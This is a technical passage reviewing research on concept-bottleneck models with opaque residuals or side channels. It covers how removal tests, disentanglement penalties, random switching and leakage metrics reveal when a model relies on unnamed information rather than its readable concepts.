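In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 100 are dangerous. The transparent module alone catches 40 of the dangerous ones. The hybrid catches those 40 and 50 more, and both raise the same false alarms. They disagree on only 50 cases, so they agree on 99.5% of cases, but removing the network would cut the detection rate from 90% to 40%.

High agreement is easy to achieve when one answer is rare. If a hybrid flags 1% of cases and its transparent module never flags anything, they still agree 99% of the time. Debot and Marra adjusted SIS for one of their datasets partly because its classes were very uneven, but an auditor who sees only the overall score cannot tell whether such an adjustment was necessary. The auditor also needs to know, for each answer, how often the hybrid gives it and how often the transparent module agrees.

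### What removal tests can show

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the network's output. Zero is the obvious choice for an added correction, because it leaves only the formula's score. For the earlier network that subtracts 10 points from everyone, setting the output to zero changes the decision for applicants whose formula scores are just above the cutoff, while replacing it with its average, −10, changes nothing. Both replacements are useful, because zero shows what the decisions would be under the formula alone, and the average shows whether the network distinguishes between applicants.

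*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component of a language model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that replacing a component's value can do. "Deletion" removes information the model was using, and only this damage shows how much the model needed the component. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training.

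To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage on average. They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which it had to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the component's average value. None of these constants carries information about the input, so the extra damage from zero or the average came from spoofing. A tester who used zero would have overestimated the importance of a typical component about ninefold.

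Debot and Marra face the same choice with side channels. They replace the signal with either its average over the training data or a value learned during training. In their rule-selecting model, using the average still amounts to applying one rule at a time, whereas a learned value lets the model apply all its rules together, so it can solve harder tasks from the concepts alone. SIS therefore depends on both the model and the replacement, and scores from different replacements aren't directly comparable.

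Developers can also prepare a model for the test. Kalampalikis and colleagues switch off the whole side channel at random during training, so the final predictor learns to work without it. Removing the side channel later should then cause less spoofing. But this training also encourages the model to rely on the concepts, so it changes the model as well as the measurement.

Removing the network shows only how much this trained model depends on it, whatever replaces it. The tester still needs to refit the transparent module by itself to find out whether the model had to depend on the network.

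### Sampling error

Testers estimate SIS from a sample, so it has a margin of error. Debot and Marra give the example of a score of 60% on 1,000 test cases and state a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That interval is too narrow. They derive it from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an estimate from n independent cases is wrong by ε or more:

probability ≤ 2·e^(−2nε²)

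Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = 0.043, so the interval should run from about 55.7% to 64.3%. The inequality only guarantees that the probability of an error of 2 points or more is at most 90%. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but the usual normal approximation, at about 3 points either way, also gives a wider interval than the reported one. Guaranteeing 2 points with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 4,600 cases.

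The problem is worse for rare cases. If 1% of cases are dangerous, a test set of 1,000 contains about ten. Even if removing the network changed none of those ten decisions, the true rate of change among dangerous cases could plausibly be as high as 26%. A tester therefore has to collect dangerous cases deliberately. If removing the network changed 50 decisions out of 100 dangerous cases, the normal approximation would put the true rate between roughly 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to show that the network matters.

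### Removal effects on dangerous cases

A removal test for safety-relevance looks only at the dangerous cases. It should count the correct alarms that disappear when the residual is removed and, separately, the missed cases that the transparent module would have caught, because the two could cancel in a net figure. In the example with 10,000 cases, removing the residual loses 50 correct alarms out of 100 dangerous cases and gains none. If some mistakes are much worse than others, the tester can also weight each changed decision by the severity of the mistake it causes or corrects.

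Medical statisticians have long used a similar method to decide whether to add a new test to a risk model. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* recommends counting how many patients move to a different risk group, preferably with groups that already guide treatment, and checking whether the moves are accurate. A common summary is the net reclassification improvement, which has two parts, as *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* explains. Among patients who later had the event, such as a heart attack, the first part is the share who moved to a higher risk group minus the share who moved to a lower one. Among patients who did not have the event, the second part is the share who moved to a lower group minus the share who moved to a higher one.

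The two parts can differ greatly. In *Holistic AI analysis of hybrid cardiac perfusion images for mortality prediction*, an AI score improved classification by a net 15.1% among patients who died but only 1.0% among those who survived, compared with a standard measure of reduced blood flow to the heart. The study compared two scores and did not remove a network from a hybrid, but evaluating a hybrid requires the same kind of breakdown. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* found that even in medicine, studies often gave the combined figure without both parts.

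There is some reason to expect that removing the correction would affect rare cases most. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) found that pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller, reduced accuracy most for underrepresented and complex classes. Kalampalikis and colleagues similarly found that the signals in a side channel for clothing images varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which their concepts could not tell apart, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identified completely. However, neither result concerns harm, and a rare class may be harmless.

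No published study of a hybrid model appears to report how removing the residual affects cases chosen by how harmful a mistake would be. The closest is probably *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026), which tested a model that predicts patients' diagnosis codes at a new medical facility. It removed the residual part of the model's internal representation without retraining and measured how much the predictions changed for different groups of codes. Predictions changed much more for codes that depended strongly on the facility. The same procedure would test whether the residual matters for safety if it grouped codes by how dangerous a missed diagnosis would be, instead of by their dependence on the facility, and counted changed decisions as well as changed probabilities.

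## Experiments on concept models with an opaque side channel

Developers add side channels to concept models because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that labelling every training image with many concepts is expensive, and that developers can hardly know in advance which concepts a future task will need. Some methods find concepts automatically, but models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

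For one of the datasets that Kalampalikis and colleagues use, it is easy to calculate how much an incomplete list of concepts limits accuracy. The images show ten kinds of clothing and accessories, and the eight concepts are broad categories such as "tops" and "shoes". The concepts are enough to identify trousers, dresses, coats and bags. But T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots are all shoes, so someone who knew every concept would still have to guess among three possibilities for these six classes. The best possible accuracy from the concepts alone is therefore (4 + 6 × 1/3)/10 = 60%. An ordinary network reaches 93%, and a concept model can match it only if it gets the missing information some other way.

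*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a more natural case, in which the task was to classify photographs of 50 kinds of animal with the list of concepts cut from 85 to 9. A linear classifier that was given the true values of the nine concepts got 76% right. The paper's model with a residual got 92% right, even though it had to predict the concepts from the photograph.

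### Forms of side channel

Side channels differ in what they supply and in what the final predictor does with it. Debot and Marra compare five designs:

| Model | What the side channel supplies | Final predictor | What the predictor can compute from concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Residual Model | A string of numbers | Neural network | Any function |
| Concept Embedding Model | Two strings of numbers per concept, mixed according to the concept's score | Neural network | Any function |
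| Linear Residual Model | A string of numbers | Weighted sum | Linear functions |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | A new logical rule for each input | The rule | Linear functions |
| Concept Memory Reasoner | A choice among learned rules | The chosen rule | Depends on the number of rules |

In the two rule-based models, an opaque network still picks the rule, and Debot and Marra show that this can hide why a rule was picked. Suppose an image has all five of the concepts on a list, and the Deep Concept Reasoner produces the rule "yes if all five are present". The rule doesn't explain why the network picked it over "yes if the first is present" or "always yes". Both would have given the same answer, even though "always yes" doesn't use the concepts at all.

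### Corrections fitted afterwards

Another option is to fit the concept model first and add a correction later. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from an ordinary network that someone has already trained. For each concept, they find a direction in the network's internal representation that separates images with the concept from images without it. An image's position along these directions gives its concept scores, and a weighted sum g turns the scores into a prediction. They then freeze g and fit a second weighted sum, r, to the whole representation:

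prediction = g(concept scores) + r(representation)

They call this a hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck model. It uses sequential training, and anyone can drop r to recover the original concept model.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the concept part got 52% right by itself and 68% with the correction, compared with 70% for the original network. The correction must have changed at least 16% of the predictions to raise accuracy by 16 points. Much of its contribution probably made up for gaps in the concept list, because a better list reduced it. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced their 170 concepts with 527 defined by text descriptions, the concept part reached 60% and the correction added 9 points. On the ten-class version of the task, the same change cut the correction's contribution from 9 points to 4.

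The correction mostly changed predictions in which the concept part had little confidence, and most of the changes fixed mistakes. A developer would hope for this, but it means that a person who reads only the concept weights will learn least about the doubtful cases.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested the design on photographs of skin lesions, using eight concepts that dermatologists look for. They measured how often the model gave a malignant lesion a higher score than a benign one. The correction raised this figure from 94.7% to 96.2% on one collection of photographs and from 73.6% to 80.1% on a second, but with a standard error of 5.6 points on the second. They do not report how many malignant lesions the model would miss without the correction.

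Freezing g does not completely prevent takeover in this design. The concept scores are weighted sums of the representation, so r can reproduce the effect of any change to the concept weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fit g with shrinkage, which leaves some of the concepts' predictive signal for r to take over.

An editing experiment suggests that the correction picks up information about the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on misleading data, such as photographs in which every table appeared with a dog, and tested them on tables without dogs. They then set the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table" and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such cases, this raised accuracy by 9.3 points in the plain concept model but only 5.8 points in the hybrid, where the correction might still respond to the deleted concept. The difference was much smaller when 30 volunteers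 chose which concepts to delete in nine similar cases, with accuracy rising by 9.9 points without the correction and 9.4 with it.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added the same kind of linear correction to post-hoc models on several datasets. The correction improved predictions slightly and did not significantly change how strongly the models responded when someone corrected their concepts.

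### Residuals that duplicate the concepts

The residual is more likely to take over when it trains at the same time as the final predictor. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) measured this by replacing an image's predicted concepts with those of a random other image in one test, and replacing the residual with random values in another. The bird photographs and knee x-rays they used have complete lists of concepts, but the concepts for CIFAR-100 only narrow each image down to a group of five classes.

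| Data and training method | Normal accuracy | With random concepts | With random residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no countermeasure | 79% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds, mutual-information penalty | 76% | 19% | 44% |
| Knee x-rays, no countermeasure | 72% | 67% | 46% |
| Knee x-rays, mutual-information penalty | 67% | 40% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100, no countermeasure | 60% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, mutual-information penalty | 60% | 8% | 11% |

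The first row is strong evidence of takeover. A model with no residual identified 75% of the birds from its predicted concepts. The model with a residual did equally well when its concepts described the wrong bird, so it can hardly have been using them. The drop to 4% with a random residual is harder to interpret, because a random residual gives the predictor wrong information as well as removing the right information. But random concepts should also give it wrong information, and they barely lowered its accuracy.

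The final predictor came to rely on the residual even though Zabounidis and colleagues gave it the true concepts during training, which in the bird data are enough to identify the species. This is consistent with the theory of competing paths if the residual learned faster, but the researchers did not measure learning speeds.

The same problem appeared with the knee x-rays. Without a countermeasure, giving the model another patient's concepts lowered its accuracy in grading arthritis by only 5 points, so a radiologist who read the named findings would have learned little about how the model arrived at most of its grades.

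Zabounidis and colleagues tried three ways of keeping information about the concepts out of the residual. The simplest penalises correlation between the concepts and the residual. The second, called whitening, transforms all the signals so that they are uncorrelated. Both remove only linear relationships, and with random concepts the bird models still scored 61% and 60%. The third method penalises mutual information, which also covers nonlinear relationships. A helper network learns to predict the residual from the concepts, and the penalty grows as the residual fits its own image's concepts better than those of other images. With this penalty, the bird model's score with random concepts fell to 19%. The penalty also lowered normal accuracy by 3 points on birds and 5 on knees, leaving the knee model slightly below the 69% of a model with no residual.

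Debot and Marra argue that removing duplicate information does not ensure that a model relies little on its side channel. The last row of the table supports this. After the mutual-information penalty, the residual carried little information about the groups that the concepts describe, yet randomising it cut accuracy from 60% to 11%. The residual now indicated which of the five classes in a group was correct. A penalty on duplication would not remove this information, because the concepts do not contain it.

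They add that separation isn't necessary either, because a predictor that doesn't use its side channel is safe whatever the channel contains. Separation can even do harm in the Concept Memory Reasoner, where the side channel needs information about the image to choose a suitable rule. If the concepts contain all the relevant information and the side channel can't share any of it, the choice of rule becomes random. Decorrelation therefore helps against takeover, but a developer who needs every decision to follow from named concepts has to limit the predictor's reliance on the side channel directly.

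Ignoring the concepts can also be reasonable when they are noisy or unhelpful. In a version of the bird data with noisier concept labels, a model with no residual scored 47% and one with a residual scored 76%, or 74% with random concepts. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) tested an extreme case, using artificial images whose concepts didn't help with the task. Its hybrid models did as well as an ordinary network, presumably by giving the concepts little weight.

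### Training for accuracy alone

Debot and Marra tested their five designs on two datasets, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for facial attributes. The models had to predict whether a face was "male", "young" and "attractive", using the other attributes as concepts, which are not enough for the task. In MNIST-Addition, the model receives images of two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The concepts are the digits, so they determine the answer.

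To keep hidden information out of the concepts, Debot and Marra also rounded each concept score to yes or no and did not let errors in the final answer change the concept predictions. Any opaque information therefore had to come through the side channel.

When Debot and Marra tuned models only for accuracy, the models scored low on SIS, the share of decisions that stay the same without the side channel. They plot these scores but do not list the values. Scores were low even for the two designs with a neural network as the final predictor on MNIST-Addition, where the concepts were sufficient and the predictor could have added the digits without the side channel. When Debot and Marra penalised use of the side channel, the same designs reached high accuracy without it. This is takeover, because the models could have solved the task through the concept route, but training for accuracy did not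 lead them to use it.

On MNIST-Addition, the linear model and the Deep Concept Reasoner could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. To recognise a sum of 1, for example, a model must accept 0 and 1 in either order while rejecting two 0s and two 1s. This is the exclusive-or problem again, which no weighted sum can solve.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating each possible sum as a separate yes-or-no question. A linear layer would be enough if the model scored every sum and chose the one with the highest score. For digits a and b, it could give each candidate sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s². Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the concepts, and the candidate s = a + b scores highest. Whether any computation is left for the side channel can therefore depend on how the model turns scores into a decision, as well as on its concepts.

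The Concept Memory Reasoner also seemed at first to need its side channel, although a large enough set of rules can express addition. Debot and Marra suspected that the model was bad at learning rules, so they gave it rules from a decision tree and let it learn three more. It then achieved nearly perfect accuracy and SIS. In the first experiment, the side channel had taken over work that rules could do, but this looked like work they could not do because the model had learned its rules badly.

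The SIS comparison probably exaggerates how much the penalty helped. Debot and Marra generally replaced the side channel's signal with an average to switch it off in models trained without the penalty, while models trained with the penalty had learned a replacement value during training. Replacing a signal with its average can do extra damage, as Li and Janson found, and this would lower the SIS of the models trained without the penalty. But such damage cannot explain the bird results of Zabounidis and colleagues, who left the residual unchanged and replaced the concepts.

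### A penalty on disagreement

The penalty works by running the model twice on each training case, once normally and once with the side channel off:

loss = error in the answer + α × error in the concepts + β × difference between the two runs

A small change to a weight usually changes no decisions, so a count of changed decisions would give gradient descent no useful gradient. The penalty therefore compares probabilities. One version uses total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the absolute difference between the two runs' probabilities of "yes". If the normal run gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.6, the penalty is 0.3, even though both answers are "yes" at a threshold of 0.5. If the runs give 0.51 and 0.49, the penalty is only 0.02, but the decision changes. The penalty therefore does little to prevent changed decisions when the probabilities are close to the threshold.

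A developer chooses β according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up. On CelebA, the most accurate linear model trained with the penalty scored 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it. Debot and Marra then compared the weights these two models used to predict whether a face was young. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights were on unnamed neurons in the side channel. With it, the largest were on named concepts such as "gray hair", and the total weight on the side channel was much smaller.

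Weights alone can be misleading, because a neuron with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its signal is strong. But the shift is consistent with the rise in SIS, which does not depend on signal strength.

Debot and Marra also compared the penalty with two other methods that encourage a model to use its concepts, using the Concept Residual Model on CelebA. One switches off the side channel at random during training. The other, "detach", trains part of the model to predict the answer from the concepts alone, while the side channel learns a correction to add to that prediction. Both raised SIS less than the penalty did, and detach raised it only slightly.

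Detach resembles sequential training. The concept part learns as much as it can from the concepts, so the side channel should mostly handle what is left over. If the model still relied heavily on the side channel under detach, takeover is unlikely to explain all of the reliance seen on CelebA.

### Switching off the side channel at random

Kalampalikis and colleagues got more encouraging results from random switching in their own model, CREAM. Its developer specifies which concepts may influence which classes, and the side channel sends each class a single number. During training, the whole channel is off with probability p, so on average training minimises

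(1 − p) × error with the side channel + p × error without it

For the clothing images with incomplete concepts, they set p to 0.9, so most of the training rewarded the model for predicting as well as it could from the concepts alone.

The final model scored 92.4%. When Kalampalikis and colleagues shuffled the side channel's signals between test images, accuracy fell by 35 points, to about 57%. A CREAM model trained without a side channel also scored 57%. The concept part had therefore learned about as much as it would have alone, and the side channel had supplied the remaining accuracy. After they completed the concept list by adding the season in which people wear each item, shuffling the side channel lowered accuracy by only 3 points.

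This also explains why the side channel's signals varied most for classes such as T-shirts and shirts. The model without a side channel stayed below the 60% that the true concepts allow, so hidden information in the concept scores does not seem to have helped much.

Concept Channel Importance, which measures how much the concepts contribute to a model's decisions, was 0.80 for the model with incomplete concepts, well above the paper's recommended minimum of 0.5. Yet shuffling the side channel changed at least 35% of that model's decisions. A model can therefore pass this test and still depend on its opaque part for a third of its answers.

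Most of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Debot and Marra comes from the training method. Kalampalikis and colleagues also trained models with other values of p. Shuffling the side channel did more damage than shuffling the concepts until p reached about 0.3 with the complete list of clothing concepts, and about 0.75 with the incomplete list. When training was close to ordinary training for accuracy, the side channel dominated even though the concepts were sufficient, which agrees with Debot and Marra's results.

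Random switching may work partly by slowing down learning in the side channel, as Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest. At p = 0.8, the side channel is on for only a fifth of the training, which would give the concepts an advantage for any pattern that both routes can learn. The side channel would still learn the patterns that the concepts can't, but later. This would explain why CREAM remained about as accurate as an ordinary network on the incomplete clothing data even when p was close to 1.

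The final predictor probably matters too. In CREAM it is usually a single layer, so the concepts have the same weights whether the side channel is on or off, and the channel can only add to their contribution. The Concept Residual Model that Debot and Marra tested uses a neural network instead. With random switching, such a network can learn to use the concepts when the side channel is off and largely ignore them when it is on. It would then do well on the removal test despite making little use of the concepts in normal operation.

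The choice of task also mattered. Kalampalikis and colleagues also used CelebA, but to predict whether a person was smiling from seven attributes, including high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth. A linear classifier given the true attributes was 84.5% accurate, compared with 78.5% for their ordinary network. A side channel therefore had little to add, and in the model they examined its output was constant, even though p was only 0.1. The constant output may also have been an accident of training, because the channel had a single output unit of a type that can get stuck at zero, after which it receives no gradient and cannot recover.

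Accuracy is a poor indicator of a shift towards the side channel. Kalampalikis and colleagues removed up to 55% of the concepts from their bird data, and CREAM's accuracy hardly changed, but the importance of the concepts fell. With p = 0.1, it dropped below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were gone, whereas with p = 0.8 it stayed above 0.5 even when only about a tenth of them were left.

### Larger side channels and the case for keeping them

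The size of the side channel also affects how much a model relies on it. Marcou and colleagues trained models on the bird data with 22 of the usual 112 concepts and a side channel of either 20 or 500 units. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting the concepts improved the answers of the model with 20 units but hardly affected those of the model with 500. A larger side channel can hold more information, and its extra weights may also make it learn faster. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

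Marcou and colleagues prevented this by adding a loss term that measures the model's error when every concept has its true value. Their model also learns how the residual tends to vary with each concept, so correcting a concept also adjusts the residual. With the added term, the model with 500 units responded to corrections about as well as the one with 20.

Espinosa Zarlenga, whose work inspired this extra term, argues that developers should not eliminate side channels and other sources of extra information. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model restricted to it will be inaccurate, and its concepts could not fully explain the right answer anyway. On this view, the extra information is benign if the model remains accurate and responds properly when someone corrects its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such information may make models less reliable on unfamiliar data or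 help them learn misleading shortcuts, but considers shortcuts a general problem of neural networks and does not try to rebut these concerns.

Debot and Marra use a stricter standard, because a model can respond strongly to corrected concepts while its side channel still carries much of the information behind its answers. For example, with all 22 bird concepts corrected, the model of Marcou and colleagues got more than 90% right, while a linear classifier given the same true concepts got 85%. The model's final predictor is also linear, so the residual must still have determined at least one in twenty of its answers.

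## Experiments on hidden information inside concept scores

A concept model without a side channel can still pass unnamed information to its final predictor, because a concept score is a number rather than a plain yes or no. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true concepts can't distinguish them. But if the model gives every cat 0.73 for fur and 0.71 for tail, and every dog 0.71 for fur and 0.73 for tail, the final predictor can identify the animal by checking which score is higher. A person who reads the scores learns only that the animal probably has fur and a tail.

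Debot and Marra rounded their concept scores to rule out this kind of leakage. Researchers call rounded scores "hard" and unrounded ones "soft". Most concept models use soft scores, which usually make the final answer more accurate.

### How joint training rewards leakage

Joint training of a concept bottleneck model minimises a weighted sum:

loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

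The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the concepts matter. Leakage can start from a chance difference in the initial weights. Suppose the final predictor gives fur slightly more weight than tail when it scores "cat". For each cat in the training data, the gradient of the answer's error pushes the fur score up and the tail score down, and for each dog it does the opposite. The concept predictor receives the whole image, so it can learn to make this adjustment. Once the difference between the scores carries information about the animal, training increases the final predictor's weight on that difference, which strengthens the push on the scores.

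Hiding information in the concept scores barely raises the concept error. Suppose the model would otherwise give two concepts, both present, a score of 0.72 each. Under the usual loss, each present concept contributes the negative logarithm of its score, for a total of 0.6570. Moving the scores to 0.73 and 0.71 raises this total only to 0.6572, because the improvement on one concept almost cancels the damage to the other. If the final predictor multiplies the difference of 0.02 by 100, the error in the answer falls from 0.693, the value for a pure guess, to 0.127. With λ = 1, this reduction is nearly 3,000 times the increase in concept error.

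### Concepts that have nothing to do with the task

Training the concept predictor first, without showing it the answers, removes this incentive but not the leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found extra information in the concept scores after both sequential and joint training, according to Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. The earlier paper also found that, whatever the training method, the concept predictors often responded to parts of an image that were not meaningful features of the concept.

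Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested an extreme case. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a model that used only those true values could do no better than guess. They trained the concept predictor first, froze it, and trained the final predictor on its scores, and the resulting model got 69% right.

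The concept predictor was trained without odd or even labels. But its score for "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and a nine may lie closer to that boundary than a zero does. The score therefore roughly indicates where an image lies among all the images. In this experiment, the score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. That direction alone was enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy, so the final predictor only had to learn how to use the score's information about it.

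A second experiment used artificial data with two input numbers and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts gave the right answer 74.5% of the time, and the concept predictor picked the right concept 87.0% of the time. A model that chained the two steps reached 95.9%, higher than either step alone and close to the 99.3% of a network that worked directly from the inputs. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the concept scores into the range from 0 to 1, the chained model's accuracy fell to 89.5%. Its accuracy therefore depended on the range of the scores, which has no bearing on what the concepts mean.

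Mahinpei and colleagues therefore warn that a model's score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors themselves do not. They also tested meaningless concepts, made by drawing random boundaries through the space of images and recording which side each image fell on. The soft scores for these concepts were always better than the true yes-or-no values at predicting whether a digit was odd or even, and their accuracy approached the 99% of an ordinary network as the number of random concepts grew.

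### Too few concepts

Leakage has more to contribute when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the model had to decide whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive. The concepts were whether each number was positive, but one model got only the first two. If those two agree, they settle the answer, and if they disagree, the third number decides. The best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is therefore 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the maximum at about 83%, but the classifier they trained on the true values also got 75%.)

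With joint training, the model classified more than 90% of cases correctly. It scored a positive case above a negative one 99.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the classifier given the true concepts. The scores for the two named concepts had absorbed information about the missing third one. Either score could predict the sign of the third number well above chance, although the three numbers were independent. This was residual computation, because the two named concepts could not do it, but it took place inside the part of the model that people are supposed to be able to read.

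Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unnamed unit to the layer, hoping that it would absorb the missing concept. It did not do so reliably, and sometimes it picked up information about the two named concepts instead. Raising λ far enough limited the leakage but greatly reduced accuracy. Decorrelating the concepts also failed, because two signals can be uncorrelated and still share information. Zabounidis and colleagues later ran into the same problem with side channels.

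Havasi and colleagues had more success with an unnamed channel because they combined it with hard concepts. After they shortened the concept lists for two datasets, a model with hard concepts and a side channel matched the accuracy of a leaky soft model. When they averaged out the side channel, accuracy fell to that of a hard model without one. Leakage and side channels can therefore carry the same information. If a developer removes a side channel but keeps soft scores, the information may move into the scores, where it is harder to notice.

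### Leakage with a complete list

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes leakage to cases in which the concepts do not contain everything the image reveals about the answer. That is the case in which a model gains most from it, but leakage also occurs when the list is complete. Havasi and colleagues showed this with the bird photographs, in which the 112 true concepts are enough to identify the species:

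| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential training | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted from the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

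In independent training, the final predictor learns from the true concept values instead of the predicted ones.

The model with λ = 0.01 got every concept right for only 0.1% of the birds, yet it identified the species as well as the best of the others. The 0.1% looks worse than it is, since a model that got 94% of individual concepts right would also score about 0.1% if its mistakes were unrelated. But the same model with λ = 0.1 got every concept right for nearly half of the birds, so the lower λ clearly made the concept predictions worse.

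The last row shows that this model didn't need leakage to be accurate. A model with hard concepts was almost as accurate, so the leaked information was used for predictions that could have been made from the named concepts. The comparison is imperfect because the hard models trained for longer and had a two-layer final predictor instead of a linear one.

The effect was milder on the same paper's hospital data. The model predicted an early warning score from 0 to 15, which staff use to detect when a patient's vital signs are deteriorating. The concepts were 22 findings such as "severe fever". Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 reduced the share of cases in which the model got every finding right from 38.7% to 32.1%, while the accuracy of the warning score stayed at about 48%.

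### Measuring leakage

Two common scores compare the predicted concept ĉ with the true concept c. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write them as follows, where y is the answer:

concept-task leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

inter-concept leakage of i and j = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] / √(H(ĉ_i) · H(ĉ_j)))

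H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The first score is positive if the predicted concept shares more information with the answer than the true concept does. The second is positive if two predicted concepts share more information with each other than the true ones do.

Suppose half of the animals in the cat and dog example are cats, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Every animal has fur, so the true concept reveals nothing about the answer. If the fur score is 0.73 for every cat and 0.71 for every dog, it reveals the full bit, and concept-task leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the score follows this pattern for only three quarters of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, it reveals 0.19 bits, and leakage is 0.19. If the tail score always has the reverse pattern,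 each score determines the other, so inter-concept leakage is also 1.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, computed both scores on an artificial task for which they knew the true rule. The models had to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The list of 12 concepts was deliberately flawed, with no concept that could describe the feet of 40% of the test robots. The leakage scores come from a single training run, and the accuracies are averages over ten:

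| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% |
| Probabilistic concept model | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% |
| Energy-based concept model | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% |

Concept embedding models represent each concept with lists of numbers, and the probabilistic model uses a probability distribution over such lists, so both can hold more extra information than a single score can. In the first three rows, accuracy rises with leakage, as expected if the extra information helps, but three models are too few to show that it does.

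Until someone corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the type of robot directly from an encoding of the image, without using its concepts. That is the only reason it seems almost free of leakage. An auditor who relied on the leakage score would wrongly rank it as the most trustworthy of the four models.

A leakage score can also count information that the model never uses. To test whether models used it, Skirzyński and colleagues fed each model its own concept predictions, rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is predicted to be present, so any loss of accuracy must come from the information it removes. They did this for the robots on which a correction seemed most likely to change the answer. The concept embedding and probabilistic models each lost about 18 points of accuracy, while the standard model lost nothing. The standard model's final predictor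 was trained on the true yes-or-no values and evidently did not use the information behind its leakage score of 0.052.

The rounding test also showed the bypass. When automated tools had chosen or labelled the concepts, the energy-based model lost 40 to 45 points once it had to answer from its own rounded concepts. A type of concept model designed for automated labels lost 5 to 11 points.

A concept predictor's mistakes can also hide leakage from the formulas. If the predictor loses 0.3 bits of genuine information about the answer and gains 0.3 bits of leaked information, the two cancel and the leakage score is zero. This matters because Moreau and colleagues found, in models that classify news articles with pictures, that poorly detected concepts leaked more than well-detected ones.

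The other weakness is that both formulas use at most two quantities at a time. Suppose the fur score is 0.71 or 0.73 depending on something irrelevant, such as the lighting, and the tail score equals the fur score for cats but takes the other value for dogs. If the two fur scores are equally common, and so are cats and dogs, each score is independent of both the animal and the other score. Both kinds of leakage are then zero, yet the two scores together always identify the animal. A neural network could exploit this, but a linear final predictor could not, because this is the exclusive-or problem again. Training may rarely find such an intricate code, but the possibility means that a leakage score of zero does not prove that nothing has leaked.

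### Why the concept layer is not a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces this leakage to the training objective. The objective requires each unit in the concept layer to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't stop the unit from containing other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. On this view, a standard concept model avoids leakage only by luck, because nothing in its design prevents it.

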